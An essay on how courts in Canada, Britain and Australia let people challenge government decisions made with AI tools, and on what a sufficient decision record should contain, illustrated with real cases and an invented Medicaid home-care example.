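Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, applied for a permit to start a business installing elevators and escalators in Canada. An officer refused the application, partly because the business plan projected profits of over $540,000 in the first year without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas argued that AI had helped produce the decision and that nobody had explained how.

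In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court accepted that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence" but held that this was irrelevant. An officer had made the decision, and it was either reasonable or not, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". He added that applicants who want an officer's whole working file must ask for it.

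The ruling is weaker authority on AI than it looks. Prehar points out that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked, and Brown's description of it as AI conflicts with the department's own account. A tool that rearranges an applicant's answers also differs from a model that summarises them, because a summary can omit or invent details.

Later judges left more room for challenges. In *Raja* (2023), the court said the applicant could try to show that Chinook had made the process unfair in his case, but he had offered no evidence that it did. Another ruling, excerpted in Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*, rejected a family's complaint because it rested on speculation about how Chinook operates.

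Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes consisted largely of stock sentences, apparently generated by Chinook, that made no sense given the facts of the case. Justice Sébastien Grammond set the refusal aside. That same week, he also set aside the refusal in *Khosravi*, where the officer had ignored a student's study plan. He did not know whether Chinook had caused that failure, but warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application".

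Karas and Asadi (2026) conclude in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that a challenger has to connect the tool to a specific error. That rule is sensible where the connection is visible, but Karas (2026) concedes in *AI and accountability* that applicants often can't get the information they would need to prove the connection.

### What the Mehrara applicants asked for

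An officer refused Fatemah Mehrara, an applicant from Iran, a permit to study for a master's degree in management at a Canadian university. According to the notes, Chinook had helped process the file. She and her son asked for the working notes, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet. They also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers had considered all the evidence.

The applicants never filed a formal motion for the documents because the department had already deleted them. Justice Michael Battista thought they should have filed one anyway, but he decided the request as if they had. The test was whether the material was relevant to the errors they alleged, and he found that none of it was.

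He compared the working notes to the officer's passing thoughts, which her final reasons had replaced. Apart from those notes, the spreadsheet only arranged information that was in the permanent system. He took the risk indicators more seriously. They come from a program that searches old applications for patterns linked to outcomes such as fraud, and he accepted that poorly chosen patterns could introduce bias. But the file was marked "N/A", and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were.

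Mehrara still won, because the officer had doubted her plan without addressing her detailed explanation of why a management course would help her run a workshop. Battista could see this by comparing the application with the reasons, so the deleted material did not affect the outcome.

He warned that it might in another case, particularly one with risk indicators. He wrote that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the duty to justify public power would mean little if nobody could understand how officials had used that power.

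His method works well when the official's reasons are poor. If a language model had drafted the refusal, it could have contained a plausible answer to each of Mehrara's points, and the working file would then have been the best evidence of whether the officer had considered them.

*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary in Administrative Law Matters, interprets *Mehrara* to mean that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such tools unless the reasons suggest a problem. It recommends access-to-information requests and new legislation instead. But an access request can come too late. MPs heard in committee evidence on openparliament.ca that officials need not keep transitory documents unless someone has already requested them.

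### When a Canadian court will order a search

Courts take a stricter view when an official relied on specific information the applicant never saw. In *Tekle*, an officer disbelieved a man after comparing his story with those of other applicants. The Federal Court held that the officer should have given him the details and a chance to respond, and noted that the other applicants' stories were also missing from the certified record. The same reasoning could apply if software flagged an application because it resembled others.

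Hiiraan Online reports a 2024 ruling about a refugee who lost his status after the border agency matched his photograph with another man's. He suspected facial recognition and asked how the agency had made the match. An investigator swore that the technique was manual and confidential, and the adjudicator accepted this. The Federal Court ruled for the refugee and criticised the adjudicator for not examining the evidence properly.

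A challenger who wants to search beyond the certified record for misconduct must now meet a test from the Federal Court of Appeal's *Jewish National Fund of Canada Inc. v. Minister of National Revenue* (2026). A charity had alleged bias in a case that did not involve AI, and the record had grown to more than 13,000 pages. Justice David Stratas wrote that an allegation alone does not justify a search. The allegation must have an "air of reality", meaning some direct or circumstantial evidence supports it, and the search's likely benefit must justify the burden.

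He recognised that refusing such orders can keep official wrongdoing hidden. But the person asking for a search can't cross-examine officials to find the evidence needed to justify it. Even a successful motion won't recover a spreadsheet the department deleted on the day of the decision.

### Generative AI in Canadian refusals

In 2026 the department refused an application from Dr Adé, a biomedical researcher with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. In its refusal letter, the department said her job involved "wiring and assembling control circuits", building control and robot panels, and programming. She had never done that work or described it in her application, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). The department disclosed in the letter that it had used generative AI in processing the file, apparently a first for an immigration refusal. It said that an officer had verified the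 generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision.

Adé's lawyer said he "would love to see what the officer saw", according to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The department reopened the file on request, so no judge had to decide whether he could see it. He would have had a better argument than Mehrara, because the error he complained of could have come directly from the tool. But a judge might still have ruled that the invented job was enough to set the refusal aside, so he didn't need to see anything more. That ruling would have helped Adé without revealing whether the tool had made similar mistakes in other files.

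In November 2026, Canada's Federal Court reviewed a decision that relied on an invented quotation, but did not find out where the quotation came from. A refugee tribunal had taken away a Hungarian man's status, citing a supposed Federal Court statement that Canadian courts have "consistently held" criminal harassment to be a serious crime. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that Justice Angus Grant could find no such statement in any of the court's rulings. He sent the decision back because the quotation answered the central question in the case.

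Nobody argued that AI had produced the quotation. The man's own lawyer blamed carelessness, and the tribunal tells its members not to use AI. Grant could check the quotation because court rulings are public. An invented fact about an applicant's bank account would be just as serious, but probably only the applicant would notice it.

### The Canadian directive

Canada's Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. It covers systems that assist officials' judgment as well as those that replace it. Before using such a system, a department must complete and publish an assessment that rates the system's impact from level I to level IV. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also document the system's decisions and give people a meaningful explanation of how and why they were made,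 with the amount of detail depending on the level.

These requirements would supply much of what was missing in *Mehrara*, but the department treats Chinook as a display tool, separate from the analytics systems it reviews under the directive. One of those systems sorts applications by complexity. Prehar says it appears to approve the eligibility of the simplest ones automatically and send the rest to officers, and he argues that this sorting is part of the decision. An applicant who reads only the officer's reasons won't learn how the system sorted her application.

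The directive is an internal policy, and breaching it doesn't automatically make a decision unlawful. But under *Vavilov*, judges should read reasons in light of published policies, so an applicant could argue that an official who failed to give an explanation the directive requires acted unreasonably.

### Britain: late reasons and the duty of candour

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Doody* (1993), although many statutes require them and fairness often does too. Once someone brings a case, however, a public body owes the court a duty of candour, which a senior judge described in 1986 as litigating with "all the cards face upwards on the table". The body must explain fully and frankly how it made the decision, including facts that damage its defence.

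In Britain, the duty of candour largely replaces a formal exchange of documents. Officials usually describe the decision in witness statements and attach the important papers, and judges order more only if they need it to decide the case fairly. A British claimant can therefore receive an explanation that an American court applying the record rule would not consider. The quality of that explanation depends on what the witness knows, and even an honest official can't disclose a system prompt that a contractor wrote and nobody saved.

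The duty also depends on officials checking before they answer. In 2022 the High Court found that the Home Office had breached the duty in a case about migrants who crossed the Channel in small boats. The department had at first wrongly denied having a blanket policy of seizing the migrants' phones.

The Court of Appeal limited late explanations in *Ermakov* (1996). Westminster council refused to house a family that had left Greece, writing that it was not satisfied they had suffered harassment there. After the father sued, a housing officer swore that his real reason was that it would have been reasonable for them to stay even if the harassment had happened. The court refused to let the council rely on this. Officials may clarify their reasons in evidence, or correct a slip such as a missing word, but they generally can't substitute new reasons.

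Judges have more latitude to accept later reasons where no statute required reasons at the time. In *Nash* (2001), the High Court asked whether the later reasons were consistent with the earlier ones, whether they were really the original reasons, and whether someone might have composed them to defend the case. A dated log would help an honest official because it could show that the point appeared in a model's output before the decision and that she had written it into her notes.

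### A working model and an untested one

In *Eisai* (2008), a drug company won access to a working computer model. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, had restricted Alzheimer's drugs to patients with moderate disease. NICE relied on a spreadsheet that estimated whether the drugs were worth their cost. It gave the company a read-only copy, so the company's experts could inspect the formulas but couldn't change a figure and rerun the calculation.

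NICE argued that a locked copy was enough for useful comments, and that releasing the full version would cause delay and raise confidentiality problems. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that fairness required NICE to release a version the company could run. The result depended heavily on how the model responded to different assumptions, and the company couldn't test that from a locked copy.

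*Eisai* goes further than a right to read the record, and its approach would suit a fraud-scoring model well. How widely it applies is uncertain, because NICE was consulting a company with expert staff about national guidance. A court might not order the same disclosure for one person's benefit claim, and an agency that rents a language model may not have a working copy to give.

In *Bridges* (2020), South Wales Police had not properly tested software that scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man whose face the cameras had probably scanned, argued among other things that the software might make more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities. British public bodies have a statutory duty to consider how their work affects equality.

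The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was. The judges thought it understandable that the manufacturer kept details of its training data confidential, but the force could not delegate its duty to a supplier. The court also found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, and that its privacy assessment was deficient.

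The force had made testing harder by almost immediately deleting the faces of people who didn't match. This protected their privacy, but it meant nobody knew how many people of each race and sex the cameras had scanned. Without those totals, the force couldn't compare error rates between groups. A separate test on volunteers could have supplied such totals without storing the faces of passers-by.

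Some British disputes end before a judge examines the software. After campaigners brought a case, the Home Office stopped using a tool in 2020 that graded visa applications partly by nationality, so there was no judgment that later applicants could cite.

### What Britain's newer rules add

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Since February 2026, organisations have been freer to make significant decisions this way, though the limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

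None of those safeguards gives people the logs. They also don't apply if an official was meaningfully involved, and the person affected seldom has the evidence to dispute that. For example, in a Home Office pilot, published in 2025, asylum officers used a tool that summarises interviews. It saved 23 minutes a case, but 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. An officer who reads the summary before deciding the claim is involved in the decision, so the applicant has to rely on the officer's reasons, the right of appeal and the duty of candour.

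An applicant could at least learn that the tool exists from a record published under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies use the standard's template to describe a tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight. The UK government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, but compliance was slow at first, and a parliamentary committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. The standard is government policy, not legislation. A record describes the tool in general and won't show what it produced for one applicant, but a lawyer can use it to ask precise questions before suing.

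### Australia: was there a decision at all?

In *Pintarich*, the computer-generated letter favoured the taxpayer. Mr Pintarich owed more than A$1.1 million in tax and interest. In December 2014, the tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest.

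An official had typed details into a template and not checked the letter that the system produced. Two of the three judges held that to make a decision, someone must reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly. The official had never considered waiving the interest, so the tax office had made no decision and Pintarich could not rely on the letter.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", because machines now do some or all of the deciding. He also worried that officials could disown letters that people had relied on. The High Court, Australia's highest court, declined to hear an appeal.

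The majority was right that nobody had thought about the interest, but its rule makes the person who receives the letter bear the risk of the agency's software. Under the same rule, if a model refuses an application and no official made a decision, the applicant can argue that her application is still pending and ask a court to order a decision. But she may be unable to demand reasons, because the right to reasons depends on there being a decision. Some Australian statutes, including in migration and social security, avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's, though no official can then explain the reasons for it.

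### The right to written reasons

Australian common law, like English law, imposes no general duty to give reasons, but a 1977 statute on judicial review requires officials to give them on request for many federal decisions. Someone entitled to challenge a decision under the statute can usually ask for a written statement within 28 days, and the official then has 28 days to supply it. The statement must set out the findings on important questions of fact, refer to the evidence or other material behind those findings, and give the reasons.

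If an official based a finding on a model's summary, the statement should therefore refer to the summary, which makes it more useful than a bare refusal letter for discovering AI use. But the right to a statement has exceptions, including most visa decisions. Officials also write the statement after the decision, and could ask a model to write it. The High Court held in *Wingfoot* (2013), a case about a medical panel with its own duty to give reasons, that the statement had to explain the "actual path of reasoning", which a new explanation composed by a model would not do.

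Many people can also appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an older tribunal in October 2024. The agency normally has 28 days to give the tribunal its reasons and the relevant documents. The tribunal can hear new evidence and make a fresh decision, so a bad AI summary matters less if the tribunal's members read the original file. Reading the file takes time, and Boughey (2026) notes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have already sharply increased the workload of many tribunals and courts.

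### How Robodebt survived individual appeals

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was designed to recover welfare payments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and was unemployed in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while she was on benefits. The government then demanded money back unless she could prove otherwise.

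The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, which an average doesn't show. In November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring that one recipient, Deanna Amato, did not owe her alleged debt. According to the orders, the official had no material capable of supporting the debt. A person's file could contain the tax figure, the calculation and the letter without containing any evidence of a debt.

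People often could not replace the missing evidence. The welfare agency asked them for payslips from years earlier, although its website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. The government's own files contained warnings about the scheme. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that departmental lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality in 2014, before it began, and that the proposal ministers considered did not mention averaging.

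Some recipients appealed to the old tribunal and won, because its members held that averages could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those first-level decisions, and the government did not appeal them to a level where rulings were published. Instead, the government corrected the individual debts and kept using the method. Publishing the calculation rules and the tribunal's rulings would have helped other recipients more than keeping a fuller file on each person.

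The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with plain explanations for the public and expert access to the rules and algorithms. The federal government accepted the idea and consulted on it from November 2024 to January 2025. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make or substantially assist decisions that significantly affect people. They must list the kinds of decision and personal information involved, but need not mention individual cases. A revised federal policy on AI, in force since December 2025, also requires agencies to assess the impact of some uses.

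### What can a challenger obtain, and when?

The table shows the usual position for someone refused by a central government body. The Canadian column describes a visa refusal.

| Stage | Canada | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the refusal | The officer's decision note, in most cases | Reasons, if statute or fairness requires them | Reasons, if the particular statute requires them |
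| Before suing | Documents through an access request | A reply to a formal letter of complaint, normally within 14 days | A statement of reasons within 28 days, where the 1977 Act applies |
| After starting a case | Complete reasons, then the certified file if the court lets the case proceed | A candid account with the important documents | In the tribunal, the reasons and relevant documents |
| AI outputs and logs | If relevant to the alleged error | If candour or fairness requires them | If they are relevant documents, or a court orders them |
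| Usual time to sue | 60 days for refusals made abroad, 15 for those made in Canada | Promptly, and within three months | 28 days under the 1977 Act |

Canada recently improved the records that immigration applicants receive before going to court. Its immigration department, IRCC, has sent officers' notes with most temporary-visa refusals since July 2025 and with most permanent-residence refusals since May 2026, though it may remove sensitive passages, according to *Explaining application refusals* (IRCC, 2025). Applicants who challenge a refusal in court should state that they have not received the reasons, even if they have the notes, so that the court will request the complete version.

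British law is the most helpful of the three for discovering AI use after a case begins. A claimant can ask directly whether a model summarised her file, and a department that knows the answer can't mislead the court about it. In Canada she first has to explain why the answer is relevant to an error, which is hard if the reasons for the decision are well written. Australia is the best of the three for someone who mainly wants a correct decision, if she can appeal to the tribunal.

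In all three countries, court review depends on which records still exist when someone asks for them. A lawyer can write to the department on the day a refusal arrives and ask it to preserve everything, but if the refusal was for a Canadian visa and was processed with Chinook, the officer's working notes may already be gone.

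## What would a sufficient decision record contain?

Asking an agency to preserve all its records helps little if it never recorded the right information. Three proposals describe what agencies should record. Cobbe and colleagues cover the whole process of commissioning, building and using an AI system, Caputo concentrates on the system itself, and Brandes focuses on the individual decision. A claimant may need all three kinds of record, because an error in her case can arise when the agency buys the tool, when it updates the model or when an official signs the decision letter.

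### Recording the whole process

Cobbe and colleagues take their approach from English administrative law and divide the process into four stages. The last column of the table below illustrates each stage with a hypothetical tool that helps a state decide how many hours of home care disabled people receive.

| Stage | What to record | A question the record could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Aims, impact assessments, board minutes, contracts and acceptance tests | Did the state buy the tool to measure need or to cut spending? |
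| Model building | Sources of data, treatment of gaps, stand-ins for things nobody could measure, and the definition of success | Did the developers treat the hours people used to get as a measure of what they needed? |
| Decision-making | Staff training, inputs and outputs, what the official saw, and what happened after the decision | Did the official see the nurse's report or only a score? |
| Investigation | Audits, their findings, any changes that followed, and what the agency disclosed to whom | Did the state already know about the error? |

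Much of the record concerns people rather than code. Cobbe and colleagues point out that those who build and use a system may not record a meeting or an abandoned design because they don't realise it will matter later. They also insist that agencies record how staff actually use a tool, because practice often departs from the written procedure. For example, a manual that tells reviewers to read the nurse's report does not show that they read it.

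Cobbe and colleagues say that records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will use them. An engineer looking for a fault may want raw logs, while a hearing officer needs a short explanation she can follow. The framework is useful for planning but weak as a legal standard, because the agency itself judges what is proportionate. Cobbe and colleagues also leave the format of the records to later guidance.

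### A file on each AI system

Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It has nine parts:

- what the system does and its role in the decision,
- where its data come from,
- how well it performs, including for different groups,
- how testers tried to make it fail,
- how the agency monitors it,
- what explanations it can produce, and their limits,
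- every change to it,
- who is responsible for it, and
- what the supplier won't disclose.

Several of these overlap with an ordinary validation file. The first part is less usual because it covers whether human reviewers use their discretion in practice, not just whether they have it. The last requires the agency to explain what it can't find out, so that a court can judge whether the secrecy is justified.

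The bigger change is that the Dossier would become part of the administrative record, so the agency would have to preserve and disclose it, and a challenger could object to gaps in it. At present, claimants generally can't enforce the White House's testing requirements.

Caputo's rule requires a new procedure when a model update is material, meaning that it substantially changes the outcomes, the factors behind them, the groups they affect or the model's basic design. For example, retraining might shift a disability tool from relying on work history to relying on medical evidence. Claimants would need to know about the change so that they could send the right documents.

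Overall rates can hide a change in which people a tool's recommendations affect. Suppose a state runs 1,000 old home-care cases through the old and new versions of a tool, and each version recommends cutting hours for 300 people. If only 210 people are on both lists, 90 would lose hours only under the new version, and another 90 would keep hours that the old version would have cut. The state should also run the old version twice to see how much its recommendations vary between runs.

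After a material change, the agency would update the Dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. One obstacle is *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that courts can't demand public comment on changes to interpretive rules if the APA doesn't require it. Caputo replies that an update that alters the standard the system applies in effect amends the rule, so the APA's own amendment process should apply. But he also describes the duties as lighter than full public comment and says only that they should grow with the significance of the change, so an agency can't tell how much a given change requires.

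His third proposal, "deference to audit", would reward agencies for doing this work. If an agency kept the Dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had independent auditors verify that it met the standards, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed, but not by expressing general distrust of AI. The auditors would include the Government Accountability Office, inspectors general and units inside the agency, and a central office would examine the most important systems.

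The presumption would need limits, because an audit showing that a tool is right in 96 per cent of cases doesn't show whether it was right about a particular claimant. Caputo confines the presumption to technical components, which should leave a court free to ask whether an official considered the claimant's evidence.

Caputo takes seriously the objection that his proposal adds procedure to a government already slowed by it. He notes that changing one number in an air-quality standard recently took three years and a 200-page explanation. His main answer is that an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions. A $500,000 audit adds $5 to each of 100,000 benefit decisions but $2,500 to each of 200 licence decisions, so the argument is much stronger for tools that handle many similar cases. Caputo accepts that if audit costs rise in step with model complexity, his proposal fails and the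 Dossier is "another sediment layer". He also hopes that researchers will eventually be able to inspect a model's reasoning directly, which could replace some of the paperwork, but he calls that speculative.

### Ten questions about one decision

For Brandes, a decision record is sufficient if it is true and if an outsider can use it, together with whatever it refers to but nothing else, to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. He arrives at ten questions the record must answer, keeping each one because leaving it unanswered would make at least one of these tasks impossible.

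The decision doesn't have to be repeatable, as long as the record states which parts nobody can repeat and why. An agency also doesn't need a full record when it applies a rule mechanically. For example, if everyone over 80 gets a free bus pass, the agency needs to log only the applicant's date of birth.

A cut in home care is rarely simple. In May 2026 a disabled Nebraskan sued the state over an assessment system that uses an algorithm to cut many people's services, according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026).

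The following case is invented. Ms Lund has multiple sclerosis and receives 42 hours of home care a week from a state Medicaid programme. A nurse visits her and writes a 14-page report. One model summarises the report, another scores her need for care, and a reviewer named Dana Reyes makes the decision. A compact record could look like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. What was proposed, and by whom? | The scoring tool recommended reducing Ms Lund's care from 42 to 28 hours a week |
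| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Her doctor asked for 42 hours, but she scored 54 out of 100, which normally means 28 |
| 3. What material was used? | Nurse's report of 4 March 2027; doctor's letter; score and its inputs; summary by model version 2.3, from the prompt "List what the claimant can do without help" |
| 4. Who decided? | Dana Reyes, care reviewer, under the director's written delegation, on 18 March 2027 |
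| 5. Under which rule, and how did she apply it? | Care Manual, section 12: a score of 50–59 gives 28 hours, and the reviewer may add up to 14 if needs vary from day to day. Reviewer's note: "Summary says she gets out of bed unaided. Score fits. Did not open nurse's report." |
| 6. What is the result, and how long does it last? | 28 hours a week from 12 April 2027 until the next assessment in March 2028 |
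| 7. What does the decision not establish? | That her illness has improved, or that she is safe alone at night |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Her sister continues to help in the evenings |
| 9. Can someone repeat it? | The score, yes. The model may word the summary differently, and nobody can repeat the reviewer's judgment |
| 10. Where and how can she challenge it? | Fair hearing, on any ground, by 16 June 2027. Her hours stay at 42 if she asks before 12 April |

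This record accurately documents a bad decision. On page 6, the nurse wrote that Ms Lund gets out of bed unaided on good days but needs lifting about four days a week. The prompt covered only what Ms Lund could do, so the summary left out the bad days. The manual allowed Reyes to add hours for this situation, but she never considered it. A hearing officer who knows nothing about AI could find the mistake by reading that page of the nurse's report alongside entries 3 and 5.

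The record helps Ms Lund only if she learns what is in it. The federal Medicaid rule in eCFR's *Content of notice* requires a notice of a service cut to give the specific reasons for the cut and the specific regulations that support it. States and insurers don't always comply. The National Health Law Program's staff page *Abigail Coursolle* describes a New Jersey case in which a young child lost nursing hours because of a secret scoring tool, and the notice gave only the result.

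A federal court in Florida considered inadequate notices in *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026), its ruling in a class action by people who had lost Medicaid. The case was not about AI. According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026), which presents the ruling from the plaintiffs' side, the court held that the state can't satisfy due process by making people seek out the reasons themselves. Most calls to the state's helpline never reached the queue. By the same logic, a state couldn't send Ms Lund only the figure "28 hours" and give the full record only to people who persisted in asking for it.

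### Four deletions

Because a state runs the programme, Ms Lund would rely on the Medicaid rules, due process and the state's law on judicial review, which often resembles the APA. Each deletion below leaves the rest of the record intact.

If the state deletes the prompt, the claimant can't show that the state asked for a one-sided summary. She can still use the nurse's report to show that the summary left out her bad days, but the state can call that omission a slip in one case. She loses the argument that the state's method ignored relevant evidence from the start, which could have helped every other claimant whose file went through the same prompt.

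Deleting the model version from the record protects the state from the charge that it used a tool it knew to be faulty. Suppose the state's tests in February found that version 2.3 dropped phrases such as "on good days" from 24 of 200 summaries, and its offices were switching to version 2.4 during March. Without the version number, the state can suggest that her summary came from the repaired model.

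Without the reviewer's note, Ms Lund can't easily argue that nobody with authority considered the evidence. The letter would read the same if Reyes had studied the nurse's report for an hour, and a court would rarely let Ms Lund question Reyes about it. Deleting the note could also hurt the state. If Reyes had read page 6 and concluded that the bad days didn't justify more hours, her note would have been the state's best evidence.

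If the rule is missing from the record, Ms Lund knows that she scored 54 but not that the reviewer could add hours for needs that vary, so she can't argue that Reyes ignored that exception. She also can't argue that the state never properly adopted the rule, which is how the Arkansas home-care recipients won. If the notice leaves out the rule too, she can challenge the notice, because Medicaid requires the state to name the regulations it relied on. But winning that challenge may get her only a more complete notice.

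### Can software check whether a record is sufficient?

Brandes designed a digital form for decision records and tested it on three invented records, about a disputed label in a dataset, an image for an advertising campaign and a change in a clinical-trial registry. He made 164 copies, each with a single fault, and ran them through schema validation, which checks whether a record has the required parts in the required format.

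| Fault | Copies | Caught by validation |
|---|---|---|
| Required section deleted | 51 | 51 |
| Answer left blank | 60 | 0 |
| Field needed for that type of decision deleted | 23 | 0 |
| Entries that don't fit together | 30 | 0 |

The program therefore missed 113 of the 164 faults. Brandes chose how many faults of each kind to include, so this is not an estimate of how the program would perform on real records. Three further checks caught the rest, but he had designed them for those faults. His other results are more informative. Validation accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. The sample records that came with his form passed every check, although they gave the same stock instructions for challenging five different kinds of decision.

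He then looked at real records produced under the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms give users reasons when they remove or restrict content and submit those reasons to a public database. The database's form covers four of the ten questions fully and two partly. It has no place to record why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. The Act does require platforms to tell the affected user how to challenge a decision, so only the public copy lacks that information.

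The free text seldom supplied what the form leaves out. It addressed any of the four missing questions in only two of 25 statements, each from a different platform. In 18 statements, it did not explain why the item broke the rule, even though the form has a field for that. The number was 24 under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted during the work. One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

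This evidence is suggestive at best. Brandes is an independent researcher who wrote the form, the invented records, the faults and the checks himself. A language model coded the 25 statements and he checked its work, but no second person coded them independently. The statements came from a database of more than 4.7 billion, and 23 of them were from a single day. They concern private companies' decisions about online content, and a welfare agency's records could be better or worse. The finding most likely to apply to government records is that people can fill in a required field without giving the information it is meant to collect.

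The reviewer's note in Ms Lund's case shows the limits of automatic checking. Software can check that the note exists, which Brandes calls conformance. A reader has to judge whether it is adequate, since "Reviewed and agreed" would fill the box but explain nothing. Checking whether the note is true requires evidence from outside the record. A record can be sufficient even if the decision was wrong. Reyes's note was adequate and true, so Ms Lund could use it to show that the decision to give her 28 hours was bad.

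### Why a false record can pass every check

Suppose Reyes had written "Read nurse's report in full" without opening it. A program that sees only the record receives the same words whether or not she read the report, so it must accept both the true record and the false one, or reject both. Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help. Brandes demonstrated this by rewriting one of his invented records so that a split decision appeared unanimous. The altered record passed all four checks and was also adequate when read.

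Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that if the same records fit both a history in which a claim is true and one in which it is false, a reliable checker can only answer "undecidable".

The remedy is a second record that the decision-maker doesn't write. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A hash-based check found none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. In Ms Lund's case, the second record could be the document system's list of who opened which file, if another department keeps it.

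Zhao would have the state define its claim before anyone looks at the evidence. A claim like "Our reviewers read the nurse's report" is too vague. The state should specify the version of its policy, the cases and dates the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and what would count as a failure. If the access list is complete and shows that Reyes never opened the report, that one case disproves the claim. To confirm the claim, the state would need evidence covering every cut in the period and every way of reading a report, including on paper.

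No one has tested this method in practice. Zhao illustrates it with an invented case and assumes that the second record is accurate and beyond the decision-maker's control. In a small agency, the person who runs the document system may report to the same director as Reyes.

### Do staff adjust their records?

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe et al., 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that keeping records had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets before an audit, then changing everything back afterwards.

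The survey doesn't show how common falsification is. Chappidi and colleagues list tactics staff may use, such as adjusting the timing of entries, describing events favourably and falsifying records, but the list is not a count of what respondents reported. They recruited participants through an online platform. Many worked in commerce, finance and professional services, and most had five years' experience or less. Some of the evasion was also innocent, because employees struggled with the technology.

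Still, the survey suggests why an official might write a false note. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one complained of an "Orwellian feeling". If Reyes's manager uses the same log to rank reviewers by speed and to discipline anyone who skips a report, reviewers are safest writing "Read in full" even when they haven't. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations could restrict the use of such records for monitoring employees. That would make honest notes more likely, but a state could not reasonably rule out disciplining officials who cut people's care without reading their files.

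Agencies can also check reviewers without relying on the reviewers' own accounts. Caputo recommends random audits and monitoring how often each official overrides the AI. For the most serious decisions, he would require officials to write their own reasons instead of clicking "Agree".

### Matching the record to the stakes

If an official needs ten minutes to complete a record like Ms Lund's, recording 10,000 benefit denials a year would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time job. Recording 500,000 spelling corrections the same way would take about fifty full-time jobs without helping anyone. Caputo similarly says that a system that recommends denying disability benefits needs extensive documentation, while one that sorts the post doesn't.

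A reasonable scale for three common uses would be as follows.

| Use of AI | Record of each use | File on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling in a letter | The letter's ordinary version history | An entry in the agency's list of tools |
| Summarising a case for an official who also reads the file | The summary, prompt, model version and list of source documents | Tests of what the model leaves out, and the name of whoever is responsible |
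| Denying or cutting benefits | Answers to all ten questions, with the score, its inputs, the summary and the reviewer's own reasons | The full Dossier, with error rates for different groups and an independent audit |

Which row applies depends on how the official uses the tool. If Reyes reads the summary instead of the nurse's report, the summary becomes her evidence and she needs the fullest record, even though the software is the same. A spelling tool can also alter the evidence, for example by changing "not able to walk" to "now able to walk", and only the version history would show the change.

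Software can fill in much of the fullest record, including the model version, the prompt, the score and the hearing deadline. The official still has to write why the matter was uncertain, how she applied the rule and what she read. The agency shouldn't let a model write those three answers without checking them, because fluent stock phrases would pass every automatic test, but Ms Lund would learn nothing about her case from them.
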